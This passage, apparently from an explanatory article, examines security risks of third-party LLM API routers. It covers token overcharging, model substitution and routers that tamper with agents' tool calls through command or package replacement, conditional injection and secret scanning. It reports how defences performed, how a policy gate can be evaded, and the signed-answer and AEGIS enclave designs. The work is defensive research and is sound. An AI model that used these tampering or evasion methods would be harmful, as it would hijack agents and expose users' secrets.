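Token counts are even harder to check. A customer can count the tokens in a visible answer, but not in hidden reasoning. A router that reports 3,000 reasoning tokens instead of 2,000 adds 4 cents to a Fable 5.2 request at list price. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can overcharge even for visible text, because the same words can be divided into tokens in several ways. If the model produced "Portugal" as three tokens, a dishonest company could report four. The paper suggests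 charging by the character, since customers can count characters themselves.

The paper is about model providers, but a router that does its own billing has the same opportunity to overcharge. The paper shows that overcharging is possible but doesn't show that any company does it. There is much better evidence that routers substitute models than that they inflate token counts.

### What customers can do on their own

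Connecting directly to the provider avoids all of these risks, but customers then need a separate account for each provider and lose automatic switching when one fails. Companies that can accept this have little reason to send an agent's traffic through an unknown reseller. Customers in countries the provider doesn't serve can't connect directly.

A company can also run its own router, which removes the outside operator but makes the company responsible for updates. LiteLLM's record in 2026 suggests that keeping it updated takes constant attention.

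Customers who keep using a third-party router can check each tool call before running it. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features, such as unusual shell commands or random-looking text. Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each call, over a connection that bypassed the malicious router.

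| Defence | Tested by | Malicious calls caught | Effect on honest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Liu, Shou and colleagues | 100%, but none from an attacker who planned for the gate | Blocked 1.0% |
| List of approved domains and packages | Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | Made up 30% to 44% of all blocked calls |
| Anomaly screening | Liu, Shou and colleagues | 89% of plain injections, 50% of replaced packages, 51% of conditional injections | Flagged 6.7% |
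| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | Made up 9% to 53% of all blocked calls |

The first two defences are nearly the same, but one caught every attack and the other caught less than half because they were tested on different attacks. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested the gate on changed download addresses and package names, which are exactly what it checks. In the test by Fu and colleagues, nearly a third of the calls created or edited files instead, and many of the shell commands needed no download. The lower figures are a better guide to how well such a defence would work against varied attacks.

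Liu, Shou and colleagues acknowledge that their gate is a coarse filter. An attacker can get past it by hosting malicious code on an approved domain, or by placing a script on the machine and running it later with a harmless-looking command. The gate also needs a list of approved packages as well as approved domains, because a substituted package comes from a domain that every developer has approved.

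With a 6.7% false-alarm rate, anomaly screening would produce about 13 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 tool calls a day, and the agent's user would soon stop reading them. When the researchers lowered the rate to 1%, the screen caught only 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the replaced packages.

Every run in the experiments by Fu and colleagues contained an attack. Attacks would be rarer in ordinary use, so honest calls would make up a much larger share of blocked calls than in the table.

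A transparency log keeps a permanent record of each request, the answer that arrived and the router that delivered it. An entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 calls fit in 13 megabytes. After an incident, the log helps the customer work out which commands ran and which passwords the router saw, but it doesn't prevent attacks. It also can't prove that the router changed an answer, because the customer has no copy of the model's original answer.

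A sandbox that contains no passwords limits the harm a malicious command can do, and approving commands by hand gives the developer a chance to refuse it. Neither measure stops the router from reading a confidential prompt.

### Signed answers

A provider could make tampering detectable by signing its answers. The client would send a nonce, a random number it uses only once, with each request. The provider would return

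signature = Sign(private key; nonce, model, tool name, arguments, reason for stopping)

Liu, Shou and colleagues propose that the provider sign each answer together with a nonce. The client would check the signature with the provider's public key before running anything. A router that changed one character of a command couldn't produce a matching signature, and the nonce would stop it from reusing an old answer. The researchers compare this design to DKIM, which lets mail servers check that a message comes from the domain it names.

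Signatures would also expose some model substitution. A router that sold Fable 5.2 and delivered Haiku 4.5 would have to pass on a signature that named Haiku. If providers signed the token counts too, customers could check their bills.

The proposed signature covers the model's answer but not the prompt, so a router could change the prompt, get the model to write a harmful command and deliver it with a genuine signature. Signing a digest of the request as well would fix this. Streaming is a harder problem, as Xie and colleagues point out, because an agent may act on the first part of an answer before the signature arrives at the end. Signatures also don't stop a router from reading and copying secrets sent to the provider.

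No major provider offers signed tool calls, as far as the published evidence shows. Liu, Shou and colleagues found none in April 2026, and the standard protocol for connecting tools also lacked the feature. Fu and colleagues were still asking providers for a guarantee of this kind in July, and Crosley, who revised his account in October, says providers have yet to release it. Some specialised gateways sign the answers they deliver, but because the signature is the gateway's, it can show what the model wrote only if the gateway's code is trustworthy.

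### A router that can't read the traffic

AEGIS, the router that Xie and colleagues built, doesn't need the provider's cooperation. It runs the small part of the router that handles plaintext in a protected part of the machine, called an enclave. The rest of the router, which manages accounts, billing and scheduling, stays outside and never receives the text. A request goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the protected part and records its measurement, a digest of the finished program, in a public log.
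2. The customer reviews the code, builds the program and confirms that its measurement matches the published one. This is necessary once per version.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the customer's machine sends the enclave a new nonce. The enclave returns an attestation, which contains the measurement of the running program, the nonce and a digest of the enclave's TLS certificate.
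4. The customer's program checks all three. If any is wrong, it sends nothing.
5. If they are right, it sends the request over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave asks the outer part of the router which provider and account to use. It receives a name and a provider key, then looks up the provider's address in a list built into the measured program. The operator therefore can't redirect the text to a server of their own.
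7. The enclave forwards the request unchanged, returns the answer unchanged and tells the outer part only how many tokens to bill, along with the status and timing.

The order of the third, fourth and fifth steps is the design's main advantage over the attested gateways that Xie and colleagues compare it with. Those gateways let customers verify the code only after sending their text, and by then a dishonest operator may already have copied it.

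The protected part of AEGIS is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to read. A count that includes more files gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. To test whether a coding agent could do the review, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. That is encouraging, but a malicious operator would hide a fault more carefully than researchers running a test.

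AEGIS adds little delay compared with a model call, which normally takes about a second or more. In a test with a local server in place of the provider, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same code running without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2 milliseconds. The median delay was 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request. In tests with real providers, all 100 requests to each of three services succeeded.

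Xie and colleagues tested command replacement, package replacement, conditional injection and secret scanning on an ordinary router and on AEGIS. All four attacks worked on the ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. This is due more to AEGIS's design, which leaves the operator no text to read or change, than to any ability to detect attacks.

The guarantee has limits, most of which the paper states. AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest, that the enclave hardware is sound, and that nobody attacks it physically or through side channels. It also trusts certificate authorities. The operator can still refuse service, choose the account, and observe the size and timing of messages.

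AEGIS also doesn't prevent billing fraud. The enclave reports accurate token counts, but the operator keeps the billing records outside it and can change them. Model substitution is much harder, because the enclave forwards the request, including the model name, unchanged. But OpenRouter, one of the three services the prototype supports, is itself a router. A customer who used it would be protected only as far as OpenRouter, which would receive the plaintext. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the design so that each router in a chain verifies the next, but they haven't built this.

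AEGIS is a research prototype, and it asks operators to give up access to their customers' data. A company that sells routing to businesses might do so to win their trust. A reseller that profits from stolen keys or copied passwords has no reason to, so customers would benefit only if they refused routers that couldn't supply an attestation.
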